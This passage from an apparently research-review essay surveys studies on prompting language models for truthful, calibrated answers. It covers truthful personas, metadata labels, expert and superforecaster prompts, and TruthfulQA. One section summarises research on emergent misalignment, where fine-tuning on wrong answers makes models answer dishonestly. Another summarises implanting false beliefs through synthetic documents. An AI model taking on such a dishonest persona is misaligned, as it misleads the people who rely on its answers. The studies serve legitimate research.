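To avoid circularity, the museum needs a description of a reliable author that it can apply before it knows who painted the picture, and that the model can recognize in text. The description must not itself be evidence for or against a Vermeer. The museum could test it on many paintings of known origin, half of them Vermeers, and check whether the predicted author is as accurate about the Vermeers as about the others.

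The author should also have the same evidence as the network. If she has less, some of what the network has learned goes unused, and if she has more, the model has to predict what she saw. Averaging over the possibilities can deal with her extra evidence, but missing evidence remains a problem, as it did with Elga's gurus, because the museum may not know what to add to the prompt.

The museum could test a description by fixing its wording in advance and asking about paintings whose origin is discovered only after the model's training ends, so that nobody could have used the answers to choose the description. The description works for such paintings if the author separates Vermeers from copies and about 70% of the claims she gives a probability of 0.7 turn out true. For a painting whose origin will never be discovered, the museum has to assume that the author's reliability carries over from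 the paintings that somebody could check. A prompt can ask for an author this reliable, but the model can predict her only if it learned from its training text to treat reliability as a trait that carries over.

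## Whether models learn which authors are reliable

A network could learn a lot about what different authors write without grouping them by how often they are right. No source is right about everything, so to group them this way, the network would have to connect a health agency that is right about vaccines with a curator who is right about Vermeer. In 2023, Joshi and colleagues proposed that networks do this using features that truthful sources share, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. They call such a group a truthful persona. A network that places an author in this group can predict true answers from her even on subjects it has never seen her write about.

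### Truthfulness on unrelated questions

They tested the idea on Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model much weaker than today's, using TruthfulQA. They recorded Alpaca's activations on each question before it answered, then had another model judge whether its answer was truthful. They trained a linear classifier on half of the questions to predict this judgment from the activations, and tested it on the other half. Its best F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was about 65%. The classifier beat chance in five of the six largest categories of question, so it was not just detecting topics that Alpaca does badly on.

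The classifier worked before Alpaca had answered, so it must have relied on something about the question. Joshi and colleagues suggest that this was the question's style or a false assumption in it. This fits the mixture formula, since a question's wording affects who is likely to be answering. But a network that only detected that a question was dubious would give the same result.

They then fine-tuned copies of Alpaca on 80% of the questions, some with truthful answers and some with untruthful ones, and tested them on 164 other questions. As a control, they fine-tuned more copies on the same number of questions from TriviaQA and MS MARCO, two question sets that don't invite popular misconceptions. The table gives the percentage of truthful answers.

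| Fine-tuning data | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | BIG-bench misconceptions, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 32 | 54 |
| Truthful answers | 74 | 58 | 59 |
| Untruthful answers | 10 | 7 | 31 |
| TriviaQA | 24 | 15 | 45 |
| MS MARCO | 38 | 21 | 49 |

Learning new facts can't explain the rise in Alpaca's truthfulness from 39% to 74%, because knowing that blood type doesn't affect personality doesn't help a model answer questions about the climate. Practice at answering questions can't explain it either, since the control sets left truthfulness the same or lower. Truthfulness also rose on whole categories that the researchers had left out of the training data, and a quarter of the training questions worked as well as all of them. Fine-tuning seems to have selected a way of answering that Alpaca already had.

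The model may have mostly learned to be contrary, which TruthfulQA rewards, rather than truthful. That would explain why truthful fine-tuning added only 5 points, with a margin of error of about 10, on the 83 questions from BIG-bench, a separate collection of tests. The drop from 54% to 31% after untruthful fine-tuning is too large to be chance, so some of what the model learned did carry over to the new questions, but the evidence for this is clearer for untruthful fine-tuning than for truthful fine-tuning.

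### Operators with two meanings

Joshi and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on equations to find out what in the training text could produce a truthful persona. Each equation starts with the name of the agent who wrote it and contains an invented operator with two possible meanings. The researchers chose one meaning at random to count as true. If the true meaning is addition and the false one is subtraction, a truthful agent usually writes that 3 and 2 give 5, while an untruthful agent usually writes that they give 1.

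Agents A, B and C write equations with all four operators, and agents D to G with only three. In one version of the experiment, A and B use the operators' true meanings at least 80% of the time and C at most 20%. In the other version, A, B and C are each truthful about a different pair of operators, with little overlap, so there is no truthful group. The network must predict what D to G would write with the fourth operator.

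When there was a truthful group of agents, the network predicted true answers on the fourth operator for agent G, who was truthful about the other three, and false answers for agent D, who was untruthful about them. Without a truthful group, its predictions followed no clear pattern. It predicted false answers for G because the agent most similar to G in the training data was untruthful about the fourth operator.

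Classifiers could also recover both answers from the activations of the network trained on data that included a truthful group, whichever agent was writing. They found the true answer at least 92% of the time and the false one at least 79% of the time, compared with less than 50% for the answer to an unrelated operation. The network apparently computes both answers and outputs the one that fits the author. If large models work the same way, choosing a truthful author would make the model output an answer it has already computed.

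But nothing in the equations makes one meaning of an operator the true one. The network learned that A and B agree, and that someone who agrees with them about three operators will probably agree about the fourth. It could then copy what A and B had written with the fourth operator. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that, on their hypothesis, a model could not extend truthfulness to a context where its training text contains no truthful statements. The two medicines are such a case, since no doctor has ever written that combining them is harmful.

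### Truth, frequency and consistency

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, removed authors and style altogether. Each of their training texts makes two statements, such as that the capital of France is Paris and that Churchill was British. With probability ρ both statements are correct, and otherwise both are random. The only clue to the second statement is whether the first matches what the network has memorized. Using this clue reduces the average penalty for predicting the second statement by up to

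$$H(\rho) = -\rho \log_2 \rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits, which is largest, at one bit, when half of the texts are true. The networks first memorized the facts and then, more slowly, developed activations that a linear classifier could separate into true and false. So a network can learn to sort contexts by truth without any help from style. Large pretrained models were also sensitive to falsehoods in the context, which biased their later predictions.

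This is useful outside the toy world only if true statements tend to appear together. In a collection of news articles, Ravfogel and colleagues found that about 2% of the events mentioned were labeled certainly false, and that two such events appeared in the same article about twice as often as expected by chance. The evidence is rather indirect, because such labels usually record whether an article presents an event as having happened. An accurate report that a summit was cancelled could therefore have the summit labeled certainly false.

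"True" in these experiments also means only "frequent", and the false statements are random, whereas real falsehoods are often widely repeated. If most pages repeated the myth that lightning never strikes the same place twice, a network of this kind would treat it as true and a physicist who denied it as unreliable.

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained networks on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once solved correctly and once incorrectly. He compared the probability of the correct solution with the total probability of all the errors his program could have produced, so a network that only matched frequencies would score 50%. When the errors were random, the largest network in the main experiment, with 86 million parameters, scored 59%. When the errors all followed the same false rule, it scored 49%, and smaller networks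 did not assign higher probability to the correct solutions either.

The pattern did not always hold. With a different false rule, which corrupted only one step of each solution, the correct solutions got 56%. Still, the pattern suggests that predicting text favors whatever is regular, and a false theory can be as regular as a true one. Like Andreas's toy encyclopedia, though, Krestnikov's problems contain no outside facts that could contradict a false theory. The risk for the proposal is that a network could learn about two internally consistent schools of thought and attach the word "reliable" to whichever one people usually call reliable.

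### Labels that mark a source

Random labels allow a cleaner test because they have no style. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) replaced the names of famous people with aliases such as "xyz". They fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters on definitions that amounted to "xyz is Cleopatra" and, in separate documents, on questions and answers about the aliases. Each definition began with one of two random strings, one used only for definitions that agreed with the answers and the other only for definitions that didn't.

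The researchers then trained the model on definitions of new aliases, some with the reliable string and some with the other, but without any questions. Afterwards the model answered questions about a new alias better if its definition had carried the reliable string. The effect was small and only became noticeable in models with at least a billion parameters. It disappeared when the strings were unrelated to reliability. When the reliable string was right 95% of the time, the model absorbed wrong definitions with that string more than right definitions with the other string.

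One result doesn't fit, because when asked directly who an alias was, the model did better with definitions that carried a third string it had never seen before than with those that carried the reliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues cannot explain this, though the model did better with the reliable string when they ran both stages of training together. They also used only toy data, and they counted a source as reliable if it helped predict other text, so a source that everyone quotes would count even if it were wrong.

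Later work suggests that models can recognize an unreliable source and still learn from it. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained models on false documents that opened with a notice saying they were synthetic and meant to implant a false belief. The models easily identified the documents as false when asked, but training on them still strengthened the false beliefs. The notices weakened this effect only for egregious claims.

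Training a model to trust a label can also suppress its internal signs that a statement is false. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) fine-tuned models to accept whatever appears inside a special tag. An internal measure of falsity for false statements in the tag fell from 1.46 in the original model to about zero after training. The trained models still held to the false claim after two rebuttals in about half of conversations, compared with under 1% for the original. When a model trusts a source this completely, a credence read from it reflects only what the source said.

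### Web addresses and quality scores

Hubinger and colleagues suggested labeling training text with its web address. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) did this in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, putting the site's address before each document for the first 90% of training and leaving it out for the rest. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way did as well, on average over ten benchmarks, as an ordinary model trained on 50% more text.

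The addresses also worked as prompts. On a test of common sense, the labeled model scored 61% with the address of Fact Monster, a trivia site, 54% with the address of the forum 4chan, and 55% with no address. For TruthfulQA, the researchers invented the address of a fact-checking site, which raised the labeled model's score from 38.5% to 40.1%. But it raised the ordinary model's score just as much, from 35.2% to 37.1%, so labels in training did not make this prompt more effective. The labeled model's higher starting score is also weak evidence that labels help, because at the three other sizes tested the labeled models scored slightly below the ordinary ones.

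When Gao and colleagues replaced every web address with a random string, the average benchmark score stayed the same. The gain in training therefore seems to come from marking which documents belong together, even if the labels themselves are meaningless. A network might use these groups to learn which sites are reliable, but it could equally use them to learn each site's topic, such as cooking.

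Quality scores seem closer to what the proposal needs. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) labeled documents with quality scores of 3, 4 or 5. The labels didn't speed up training, and prompting the model with the top score raised its average over nine benchmarks only from 46.6% to 47.0%. The study also failed to reproduce the gains from Gao and colleagues' method, perhaps because it used different data and tests. A follow-up, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), reported that scores at least ten times finer helped. A model trained with them matched the ordinary model after training on 60% as much text.

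The scores are another language model's ratings of how educational each page is. A well-organized page that repeats a misconception could score higher than a rude forum post that corrects it. The dataset also excludes every page that scored below 3, so the models had little chance to learn what the worst sources are like.

Labels may also have a drawback. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found, using artificial text, that networks trained with labels become worse at inferring the source from a short prompt without a label. A user would then have to supply the right label, because a brief description of the author would have less effect.

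### How current models weigh sources

*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports that when two sources in a prompt contradict each other, current models tend to side with the one presumed more credible. But no model in *The SMeL Test* (2025), a media literacy benchmark, did this consistently, and Llama models favored whichever source came first.

Models also differ widely in how they respond when a prompt states a source's reliability as a number. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), Gemma followed a wrong answer 1% of the time when the prompt described its source as 20% reliable and 59% of the time when the prompt described it as 90% reliable. Qwen3-32B followed the wrong answer at similar rates under both descriptions. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), versions of Gemma and Qwen answered questions with a hint from a predictor of stated accuracy. They should have ignored the hint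 when the stated accuracy was 25%, which was chance, and avoided the suggested answer when it was 0%. In both cases they moved towards the suggested answer.

A model might fail such tests because it misjudges the source, or because it judges the source correctly but doesn't use that judgment. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes Learn2Discern, a benchmark that separates these two failures. The proposal could fail in either way, because the network must first recognize the reliable author in the prompt and then base the predicted answer on that recognition.

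### Mistaken authors and dishonest ones

The untruthful fine-tuning that made Alpaca less truthful might have shifted it towards authors who are mistaken or towards authors who lie. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) help to separate these possibilities by fine-tuning Qwen3.6-27B on harmless but wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted into five levels of wrongness. The model gave misaligned answers to 4% of unrelated questions after training on the mildest errors in mathematics, and to more than 60% after training on the worst. Researchers call this spread of bad behavior from a narrow subject *emergent misalignment*.

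The fine-tuned models gave wrong answers to open questions, but on multiple-choice questions they still gave more probability to the true answer. Their activations also shifted towards dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism. These results suggest that the models were imitating a dishonest author, since a mistaken author would choose the wrong option on multiple-choice questions too.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained the model to assert a false version of a single fact, such as a recent news event. They made one kind of training data by instructing a model to assert the falsehood and never admit it, and a second kind by describing a world in which the falsehood was true. They removed these instructions before training. For 11 of 12 facts, the second kind of data caused less misalignment. With the first kind, misalignment had a correlation of 0.96 with how strongly a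 truth probe still favored the real fact after training.

The claim was false in both cases, so its falsity can't explain the difference. The difference seems to depend on whether the network still represents the claim as false while asserting it. I think this is better evidence than the TruthfulQA results that a model's representation of an author depends on the model's own estimate of the truth. But the two kinds of data also differed enough in wording for a simple word-counting classifier to separate them. The model's estimate of the truth can also be out of date. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues point out that a correct update looks like a falsehood to a model that has learned otherwise, so the model might mistake an author with newer information for a liar.

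It is less clear that such training moves a model to one new author. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that incorrect answers in many subjects activate the same "misaligned persona" features, and that a little benign training reverses the change. However, *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) found that some of these models give harmful answers while identifying themselves as aligned. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that the training also damages a model's ability to keep personas apart, since repeated answers under one persona become less stable. Some of the lost truthfulness may come from this damage.

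Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* that training on human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but training on questions and answers made from the same content did. Emergent misalignment may therefore be better evidence about how a post-trained model takes on a role than about how a base model learns which authors are reliable.

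### A test that could separate truth from agreement

A better experiment would combine random labels with consistent errors. Researchers could train a network on text from two equally large groups of authors with the same style. The first group's claims would match measurements that also appear in the training text, and the second group's claims would follow a consistent false theory. On one subject, the training text would include measurements and claims from the second group but nothing from the first.

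The researchers would then ask the network what an author from the first group would say about that subject. A network that had learned only which authors agree with each other would have no answer to copy, so it would have to guess or repeat the second group. A network that had learned that the first group's claims follow the measurements could work out the answer from the measurements. For the two medicines, it would predict from patients' blood tests that a reliable author would call the combination harmful. Joshi and colleagues' arithmetic experiment was close to this design, but A and B had already shown the network the true meaning of the missing operator.

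## What happens when a model is told to answer as an expert

The simplest way to ask for a well-informed author is to start with a persona prompt, such as "You are a physicist," which tells a model to answer as a particular kind of person. If the proposal is right, such a prompt should improve the model's answers whenever less informed authors would otherwise have influenced them. Most tests have counted correct answers, though a few have recorded confidence or scored forecasts. The main tests all used post-trained models, although the proposal fits base models best.

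### Expert personas on exam questions

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, tested six fairly small models, including two trained on the written reasoning of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. They used another language model to write 12 personas, each at three lengths. The shortest version, about five tokens, might be "You are a mathematician." The longest, about 150 tokens, describes a rigorous mathematician who double-checks every operation and watches for sign errors. They put the persona either in the system message (text that a developer places before the conversation) or in the user's message. The placement made little difference to Qwen and Mixtral but more to Llama.

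They measured knowledge with MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They counted as the model's answer whichever of the letters A, B, C and D had the highest probability as the next token. Accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with the shortest expert persona and 66.3% with the longest. These figures seem to come from Qwen2.5-7B, which has a baseline of 71.7% elsewhere in the paper. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for each of the five models with full results.

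| Model | No persona | Empty system message | Average over 12 personas | Persona matched to the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7 | 71.3 | 66.9 | 69.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8 | (no default to remove) | 58.4 | 58.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 | 64.0 | 49.1 | 46.3 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1 | 51.0 | 49.5 | 50.5 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6 | 51.5 | 35.1 | 34.4 |

A matched persona always did worse than no persona, and for two models it did worse than the average persona. Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona shifts a model toward following instructions and away from recalling facts. This fits their finding that longer personas reduce performance more, and that performance drops further in models trained harder to follow system messages.

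Llama's accuracy on social science questions fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The new system message probably disrupted the way Llama assigns probabilities to answer letters, since predicting a less informed author wouldn't normally put a model below chance. The persona for these questions was also not an expert but a "highly capable and genuinely helpful assistant". Deleting Llama's default system message without replacing it lowered its accuracy by 4.4 points.

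Hu and colleagues also used MT-Bench, which has ten two-part questions in each of eight categories. Another language model scored the answers from 1 to 10. Long expert personas improved the scores in five categories and lowered them in three:

| Category | Change with a long expert persona |
|---|---|
| Extracting information from text | +0.65 |
| Science and engineering | +0.60 |
| Reasoning | +0.40 |
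| Writing, roleplay | Higher |
| Mathematics | −0.10 |
| Humanities | −0.20 |
| Coding | −0.65 |

These numbers are rough because they come from so few questions. In the paper's fuller results, Qwen's score changed by +0.20 for extraction and −0.85 for humanities. Mistral did worse in all eight categories when told to answer as a matched expert, and its average score fell from 8.74 to 7.16.

Hu and colleagues attribute the gain in science to better-structured answers, which the judging model scores higher, and not to new knowledge. The mathematician persona could make the mathematics worse. When asked for the probability that two dice total at least 3, Mistral correctly answered 35/36 without a persona. As a mathematician, it counted nine ways to get a total below 3, when there is only one. Every persona, whatever its subject, improved the two reasoning models' results in reasoning, coding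 and science, so expertise can't have been the cause.

The researchers then built PRISM, a system that learns when to use behavior copied from the personas and when to leave the model alone. On the factual questions in MMLU, it used that behavior only about 6% of the time, and Qwen's accuracy stayed at 71.7%.

### Larger tests and more positive results

The earlier *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) tested nine models on 2,410 MMLU questions with many more roles, 162 in all, from lawyer and software engineer to mother and stranger. (A later version tests models from 2024.) The models did not do significantly better with any role than with none, and with some roles they did worse. Roles that matched the subject of the question did slightly better than those that didn't.

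For nearly every question, some persona may lead to the right answer. When Zheng, Pei and colleagues chose the best persona for each question after seeing the results, accuracy rose significantly, but methods that had to choose in advance often did no better than picking a persona at random. With 162 personas to choose from, luck alone could produce the gain from choosing afterwards. If each persona independently had a 5% chance of leading a model to the right answer, at least one would succeed more than 99.9% of the time.

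*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favorable result from nine models on 27 tasks covering factual questions, reasoning and mathematics. Expert personas did not do significantly worse than no persona on 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of persona. Llama-3.1-70B did best, improving on 37% of tasks and getting significantly worse on none when told it was an expert in a fairly specific field, such as ancient history. When told it was an expert in a very narrow field, such as Minoan civilization, Gemma-2-27B did worse on 22% of tasks and better on 11%.

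The studies disagree partly because they define success differently. Luz de Araujo and colleagues hold that a model should ideally be competent without being told that it is an expert, so they require only that an expert persona not make its answers worse. A persona that never changed an answer would score 100% on their measure, but Zheng, Pei and colleagues would report no benefit. The narrower personas could also act as hints, because another model wrote them after reading each question. For example, telling a model that it is an expert in the "properties of the ceiling function" indicates which mathematics it will need.

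The results for Qwen2.5-7B are harder to reconcile. Zheng, Pei and colleagues found that none of their 162 roles affected its score, yet in the PRISM study a five-token persona seems to have lowered it by 3.6 points. Zheng, Pei and colleagues asked 2,410 questions, so they should have been able to detect a fall of that size. The two studies used different prompts, and Hu and colleagues also put five worked examples before each question, so the prompt layout may explain the difference.

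Models are sensitive to details that should make no difference. When Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave models personas with a particular name or favorite color, accuracy fell by almost 30 points in the worst case. This exaggerates the typical effect, because they reported the worst result from each group of such personas. Even so, it suggests that a fall of a few points under an expert persona may have nothing to do with expertise.

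Measuring accuracy alone may also miss some of a persona's effects. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) compares answers to the same task with and without a persona, and checks them for both expert content and unsupported details about the real world. If a model answering as an expert described an X-ray that nobody had supplied, the description would count as both.

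### What accuracy leaves out

The proposal is about probabilities, and accuracy is a poor measure of them. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a yes-or-no question a probability of 0.55, and an expert persona raises this to 0.95. Researchers who count only the more likely answer will mark the model right both times and miss the change in credence. Hu and colleagues counted only the most likely letter, and Luz de Araujo and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which has a similar effect.

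An expert persona also can't improve answers to exam questions much, because people who write answer keys usually know the subject. In the mixture formula, the format of the question already puts most of the weight on well-informed authors. Suppose they have a weight of 0.95 and give the right answer a probability of 0.9, while other authors give it 0.4. The mixture gives it 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.4, or 0.875. A prompt that raised the experts' weight to 0.99 would raise this only to 0.895. A persona could help much more in the lightning example, where experts started with 20% of the weight.

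### When confidence changes and accuracy does not

Stated probabilities can change with a persona even when answers don't. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, gave Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o sets of ten multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. To measure accuracy, they told the model that it was an expert or a layman and asked for its answers. To measure confidence, they described a person who was an expert or a layman and asked how many of the ten questions that person could answer correctly. All three models predicted higher scores for the expert than for the layman, but their own accuracy stayed about the same in either role.

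The estimates about A may be sensible, since a real physicist would answer more physics questions correctly than a layman. But the model has the same knowledge in both roles. Suppose it gets six questions right in either role, but predicts nine for the physicist and four for the layman. Those predictions might be correct about people, but they would be wrong about the model's own answers.

A model that has learned how confident experts are can reproduce that confidence on questions where it lacks their knowledge. A researcher who took the expert's confidence as the model's credence would therefore get a number that is too high. More generally, if two personas give the same answers but differ in average confidence, at most one of them can be calibrated.

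The gap can appear even when the question isn't about A in the third person. Xu and colleagues also told models that they belonged to a particular race, gender and age group, and asked how many questions "you" could answer. Llama and Claude became underconfident in these roles, by amounts that followed stereotypes, though their accuracy changed little. GPT-4o's confidence stayed closer to its accuracy.

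By contrast, the earlier *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) found that adding "You are a confident GPT" or "You are a cautious GPT" to the prompt made little difference to accuracy or stated confidence. These adjectives describe a manner and don't imply that one speaker knows more than the other. Stated confidence may depend mainly on how much the person described in the prompt is supposed to know, though the two studies differ in too many ways to establish this.

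Even without a persona, a model's stated confidence can depend heavily on how a researcher asks for it. Xu and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 100 short factual questions. When it gave an answer and a confidence together, its average confidence was 87% and its accuracy was 31%. When it only estimated how many of the questions it could answer, its average confidence was 25% and its accuracy was 36%. The probability a model gives when answering as an expert would have to be stable under changes like this before anyone could treat it as the model's credence.

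### Superforecaster prompts

Forecasts offer a better test, because researchers can score the probabilities directly. Several research groups have told models to answer as superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting events. The prompt in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) starts with this instruction, then explains calibration and scoring and supplies news articles. A good result with such a prompt wouldn't show how much the persona contributed.

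Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested 37 changes to a plain request for a probability, one of which was a short superforecaster persona. They gave four models 100 yes-or-no questions that had answers by the end of 2024, months after the models' training data ended. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gets 0.25.

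The models' accuracy scores averaged between 0.208 and 0.227, and the superforecaster persona improved them by only 0.001, which was not statistically significant. But the persona did make the forecasts more extreme. Their average distance from 50% rose from 13.4 to 17.1 percentage points.

A simplified case shows how this can happen. If an event happens with frequency *p* and the forecast is always *q*, the expected Brier score is

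$$(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

Suppose every forecast moved from 63.4% with the plain prompt to 67.1% with the superforecaster prompt. The scores would be equal if *p* were 65.25%, halfway between the two. The forecasts would then be slightly underconfident with the plain prompt and overconfident by the same amount with the superforecaster prompt. Someone reading a credence from the model would get a different number with each prompt and couldn't use the scores to choose between them.

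Only two of the other prompts had a significant effect, and both made the forecasts worse. One of them told the models to use Bayesian reasoning. In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues combined prompts and added two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini, but again no prompt reliably helped. Describing a good forecaster or her methods did little to improve the forecasts in these experiments, though current models might respond differently.

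### Being an expert and predicting one

"You are an expert" and "What would an expert say?" ask for different predictions. With the first, the model is supposed to predict the expert's own reply, which gives P(yes | *a*\*, *q*), the quantity the proposal uses. With the second, somebody else answers a question *about* the expert. If *b* stands for the possible kinds of people answering and *q*′ for the new question, the probability of "yes" is

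$$\sum_b P(b \mid q') \times P(b \text{ thinks } a^* \text{ would say yes})$$

When a model is told to answer as an expert, its answer depends on what other people think experts believe. Someone who thinks that lightning never strikes the same place twice probably expects physicists to agree. In a post-trained model, the answer usually comes from the assistant, which may be better informed, but its beliefs about experts are still an extra source of error.

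In *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025) compared models' predictions about personas with what the models did when playing them. They used the trust game, in which a player with $10 decides how much to send to a partner. The amount triples on the way, and the partner decides how much to return. The researchers asked two Llama models and one Gemma model how traits such as age and openness would affect the amount people sent. They then had each model play the game as 50 different personas.

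After reading the rules, the models ranked the levels of each trait by how trusting people at each level would be. The median rank correlation between these rankings and the models' play was 0.4 or 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. When the models instead predicted amounts in dollars, the correlation was 0.83 for Gemma, 0.50 for the larger Llama and zero for the smaller one. They also greatly overestimated how much some traits would matter. These correlations are rough, partly because some traits have only three levels, so a random order would match exactly one time in six.

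Putting a model's own predictions into the role-play prompt raised the correlation to 0.80 in the larger Llama and 1.00 in the smaller one, but lowered it to zero in Gemma. Mannekote and colleagues then altered the predictions before adding them to the prompt. Even with small changes, the models' play often matched the prompt's description poorly. In a longer game, the models also predicted the moves they would make as a given persona, and their errors mostly grew over six rounds.

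There is no correct answer to how much an invented person would send, so the experiment doesn't show whether the predictions or the play were wrong. But if "the expert's answer" can vary in the same way, the proposal has to specify how to ask for it. The first-person form fits the definition better, as long as the model predicts the expert and not an assistant pretending to be her. None of these experiments compared the two forms on the same factual questions. Zheng, Pei and colleagues found that "You are talking to a lawyer" worked slightly better than "You are a lawyer", but the first prompt told the model who its audience was and didn't ask what the lawyer would say.

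### Why an expert prompt might do nothing

One explanation for the lack of improvement with an expert persona is that a post-trained model already answers as the best author it can predict. Its developers trained it to be helpful and accurate, and the "no persona" condition often includes a default system message that calls it a helpful assistant. This explanation suggests that a layman persona should make the model less accurate, since it replaces a good author with a worse one, but Xu and colleagues found little change. The models may have kept answering as themselves, which would be expected if Kang and colleagues are right that post-training makes the author largely independent of context.

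Another possibility is that the persona changes only style. This would explain why an expert persona can raise stated confidence, and a judge's scores for structure and tone, without changing the facts in the answer. It doesn't explain the lower MMLU scores in the PRISM study, where the models wrote no text and scoring used only the probabilities of four letters. But a persona could also disturb those probabilities without changing who the model predicts is answering.

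The third explanation, that a prompt can't add knowledge, is true of any persona that contains no information about the question. But it explains the null result only if the model was already using what it knew, or had never learned the answers to the questions it got wrong. When a model has learned the truth and still repeats a popular mistake, the proposal predicts that an expert prompt should help. Such cases are rare in exam questions and more common in questions that invite misconceptions, which is why researchers often use the latter to test prompts that ask for truth.

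### An experiment on base models

Testing base models would separate these explanations better, because they haven't been trained to answer as an assistant. Gao and colleagues prompted such a model with web addresses, which affected its accuracy, but an address may also indicate a site's subject or format, so the test didn't isolate the effect of expertise.

Researchers could train two copies of a base model on pages about the animals of an invented island. The first would train on pages by biologists, who state the facts, and many more pages by tourists, who repeat myths that contradict those facts. The second would train only on the tourists' pages. Both would then predict a "yes" or "no" answer on a new page. The page might say that a biologist is answering, say nothing about the author, or mention only the author's favorite color. The researchers would score the probability of each answer,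 not just which answer is likelier.

If naming a biologist didn't change the first copy's probabilities, that would support the view that personas change only style, since a one-word answer leaves no room for style. If it improved the first copy's probabilities but not the second's, the prompt would have brought out knowledge the first copy already had. The line about a favorite color would show how much adding any line changes the probabilities.

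The researchers could then train the first copy as an assistant, using no questions about the island, and test it again. If it gave the biologists' answers whether or not the prompt named a biologist, it would already be answering as its best author. If it repeated the tourists' myths with either prompt, post-training would have made it less responsive to the author named in the prompt without making it answer as the best one. An expert prompt would have no effect in either case, but in the second the model would contain better information than its answers show.

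## What happens when a model is prompted to be truthful

Another approach is to prompt the model directly for the truth. In 2021, researchers tested such prompts on a base model, using questions that tend to elicit popular misconceptions.

### Questions that people get wrong

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer falsely, on subjects from health and law to superstition. The paper mainly tests GPT-3, a base model from OpenAI, and distinguishes two reasons for the model's false answers. GPT-3 got 1,241 × 123 wrong because it had not learned enough about multiplication. But when it wrote that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, the reason may be that it had learned its training text well. Lin and colleagues call an answer that is false but probable in the training text an *imitative falsehood*.

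A better predictor should produce more imitative falsehoods, and larger models did. With a standard prompt, 37% of answers from a GPT-3 model with 350 million parameters were true, compared with 20% from one with 175 billion. These figures overstate the decline, because the small model often gave empty answers such as "You smash a mirror," which count as true. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose slightly, from 14% to 18%. Larger models still did worse when the researchers compared the probabilities of fixed true and false answers, a test in which a model can't benefit from being vague.

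The form of the questions doesn't seem to be the problem. GPT-3 wrote that broomsticks can be used for flying, but when the researchers changed "broomsticks" to "mops", it wrote that they can clean floors. On a set of questions altered this way, larger models were more truthful than smaller ones.

### Professor Smith and other authors

Lin and colleagues gave the largest GPT-3 six different prompts. The "helpful" prompt introduces a Professor Smith, who has been told to research each answer, avoid common myths, and reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. The "harmful" prompt shows a conspiracy theorist answering questions. Two others present the answer as part of an online chat or a blog post, without mentioning truth. The default prompt is a short list of trivia questions with correct answers.

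This seems to be the closest published test of the proposal on a base model. GPT-3 had no training as an assistant, the questions separate popular opinion from expert opinion, and the prompts change who is likely to be answering. The table gives percentages of all answers, except in the last column, which is the next-to-last column divided by the one before it.

| Prompt | True | Informative | True and informative | True, among informative answers |
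|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default (trivia) | 20.4 | 97.6 | 18.2 | 19 |
| None | 28.9 | 94.0 | 23.4 | 25 |
| Blog post | 35.7 | 86.9 | 24.0 | 28 |
| Online chat | 47.5 | 75.0 | 23.3 | 31 |
| Helpful (Professor Smith) | 58.1 | 63.3 | 21.4 | 34 |
| Harmful (conspiracy theorist) | 12.5 | 97.7 | 10.9 | 11 |

The helpful prompt raised the share of true answers by 38 points over the default, but about nine-tenths of this gain came from answers that were true but uninformative, such as "I have no comment." The share that was both true and informative rose by only 3 points, and it was slightly higher with no prompt than with the helpful one.

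The figure in the last column rises from 19% to 34%. It is closer to what the proposal would use, since the assent ratio leaves out replies that evade the question. If the professor had declined questions at random and otherwise given the default answers, only about 12% of all answers would have been true and informative, rather than the actual 21%. So the prompt must have made GPT-3 decline more often on questions it would otherwise have gotten wrong, or replaced some false answers with true ones.

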